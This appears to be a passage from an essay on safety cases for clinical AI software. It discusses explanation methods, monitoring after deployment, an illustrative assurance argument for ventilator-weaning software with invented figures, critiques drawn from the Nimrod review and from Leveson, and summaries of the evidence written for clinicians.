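Gigiu's simulated example is an early-warning system for sepsis. A SHAP analysis shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count, and too little to breathing rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. The developers record a new hazard, that the model may miss patients with unusual symptoms, then add data and retrain the model. The new ranking of the inputs is better balanced, explanations of individual cases fit what doctors know about the body, and clinicians review some contrasting examples. After release, the developers periodically check whether the ranking has shifted.

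The hazard log entry is a good use of an explanation because it gives the developers a specific fault to look for. The second half of the example is less convincing, because a better-balanced ranking doesn't show that the model now misses fewer patients with unusual symptoms, and Gigiu doesn't report how many it misses. The developers should test the retrained model on those patients before closing the hazard.

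The clinical evaluation comes closest to providing evidence about reliance, but it mainly tests whether clinicians can interpret the explanations and agree with the reasoning. Results from the 86 doctors who tried the AI Clinician show that doctors' opinions of an explanation can be unrelated to their behaviour. The evaluation would be much more informative if it included wrong recommendations and measured how many of them clinicians reject with and without explanations. Gigiu treats explanations only as supporting evidence, and nobody has yet tried the scheme in a working NHS service.

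### New hazards after approval

A system that was safe at launch can become unsafe as its surroundings change. Habli and colleagues argue that a fixed safety case can't account for these changes, partly because the software itself changes how people work. For instance, doctors in a unit that starts using weaning software may examine patients' coughs less often, although the original evidence came from doctors who always examined them.

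Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks whether the model still meets its targets while it runs, from offline monitoring, which checks whether those are still the right targets. Their example is software for diagnosing prostate cancer from tissue samples. Once it was in clinical use, staff recognized that the software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the tissue on its map, a hazard missing from the original analysis. This would count as a success in accuracy figures, but a pathologist who trusted the map could underestimate how far the cancer extended.

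In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues treat regulatory approval as necessary but possibly not sufficient, because the way a hospital fits the software into its work can create new hazards. Studies in real laboratories can find some of these hazards. Oxford University Hospitals' *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) reports encouraging results from one such study, which used AI on prostate samples as part of routine work. But the software, scanners and staff keep changing after a study ends.

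A safety case should specify in advance which events will reopen it, such as a software update, new equipment, a different group of patients, a serious incident or a sustained change in how often clinicians override the system. A fall in overrides could mean that the software has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking its output, so the hospital would have to find out which.

### An illustrative argument for relying on weaning software

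This illustrative argument, with invented figures, is about the software that gave Mrs A a 79% chance of staying off the ventilator. The top claim is that doctors on this unit are justified in following a recommendation to extubate an adult who has a strong cough and few secretions, unless there is a listed reason to override it. The listed reasons are a recent dose of an opioid, a missing measurement, and an update that the unit has not yet tested.

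| Subclaim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The recommendations are right often enough for these patients | A trial period in which the software runs but doctors can't see its output, with a target set beforehand for how many patients need the tube back within 48 hours |
| Doctors recognise patients whom the top claim doesn't cover | A test with realistic cases, including patients with a weak cough and good measurements |
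| Doctors make better decisions with the recommendations than without them | A randomised simulation that includes wrong recommendations, some of them hard to spot |
| The unit will notice if any of this changes | Regular counts of failed extubations and overrides, and a named consultant who can switch the software off |

Mrs A has a weak cough, so the top claim doesn't cover her. Her doctor can see, without knowing how the software calculated the 79%, that the hospital has no evidence for relying on it.

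Evidence for the first subclaim would take time to collect. If 10 of 100 patients needed the tube back, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. The unit would also learn the result only for patients whose doctors removed the tube. If the software recommended extubation and the doctors waited, nobody would know whether the patient could have managed without the tube. The trial would therefore provide little evidence about cases where the software and the doctors disagree, which are the cases where reliance makes a difference.

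The fourth subclaim needs a rule for when to suspend the software, such as when five or more of any batch of 20 patients need the tube put back. If the true failure rate stayed at 10%, a batch would trigger this rule by chance about 4% of the time. If the rate rose to 25%, a batch would trigger it about 59% of the time, so the unit might need two or three batches to notice. A lower threshold would detect the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

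The argument would fail if, for example, doctors in the simulation extubated 10% of patients with a weak cough when working alone, but 30% when the software recommended it. The recommendations would be leading doctors to ignore a weak cough, even though they might still say, correctly, that it is a reason to wait. This could happen without the software becoming any less accurate. The unit could make the software withhold its recommendation until a nurse has recorded the strength of the patient's cough, and then run the simulation again.

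### One-sided arguments and paperwork

A hospital that has already paid for the software will want the top claim to be true, and critics of safety cases consider this a serious weakness of the method. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, because Nimrods had flown for decades. They treated the work as a box-ticking exercise, left many hazards unresolved and missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft.

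Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says the format of an assurance case encourages confirmation bias, because someone who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should instead try to show how the system could cause harm.

This objection applies mildly to the analysis of the AI Clinician, because the team included the system's developers, who helped to choose the hazards, design the penalty and count the results. The team did look for dangerous behaviour, as Leveson would want, and reported that many unsafe recommendations remained. But an outside team might also have included sudden changes in dose among the hazards.

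Defenders of safety cases reply that the argument can include objections to its own claims. A reviewer attaches a counter-argument to the claim it challenges, and it stays there until somebody answers it. The current GSN standard has notation for this. In the weaning example, a reviewer might attach "doctors may stop checking the cough" to the third subclaim, and the simulation would then have to address it. This makes an objection harder to ignore, although somebody still has to think of it.

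The other common reply is independent review. In Imrie and colleagues' version of AMLAS, a separate team plans the verification. That should help, but the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do its job properly. Reviewers need enough time and clinical knowledge to find faults, and enough authority to delay a launch. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" to remind people what they are for.

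### What clinicians should read

There seems to be little research on whether clinicians read safety cases. Most probably don't, since a full case can be long and technical, and even the engineers who build the software may have little patience for it. One manufacturer in Laher and colleagues' workshops said its engineers could see safety as extra work and wanted it in the least time-consuming form. Hospitals usually leave the full case to a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in managing software risks.

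Gigiu suggests giving simple explanations to clinicians, detailed records to safety officers and technical diagnostics to developers. A summary for clinicians should also include the limits of the evidence, which they need more than an account of the model. For the weaning software, it might read:

- **Use it for:** adults on this unit with a strong cough and few secretions.
- **It does not know about:** coughing, secretions or recent opioids. Check all three.
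- **Results here:** 10 of 100 such patients needed the tube back within 48 hours.
- **Do not follow it if:** a measurement is missing, or the screen shows an untested update.
- **If it seems wrong:** follow your own judgement and tell the consultant in charge of the software.

A doctor on a night shift may not remember a page she read during training, so the most important limit should appear next to the recommendation. Mrs A's doctor would see "cough not assessed" beside "79%". The hospital should test this design as it would test an explanation, by giving doctors some wrong recommendations with the warning and some without it. If the warning does not lead doctors to reject more of the wrong recommendations, the hospital needs a stronger control, such as blocking the recommendation until someone has checked the cough.
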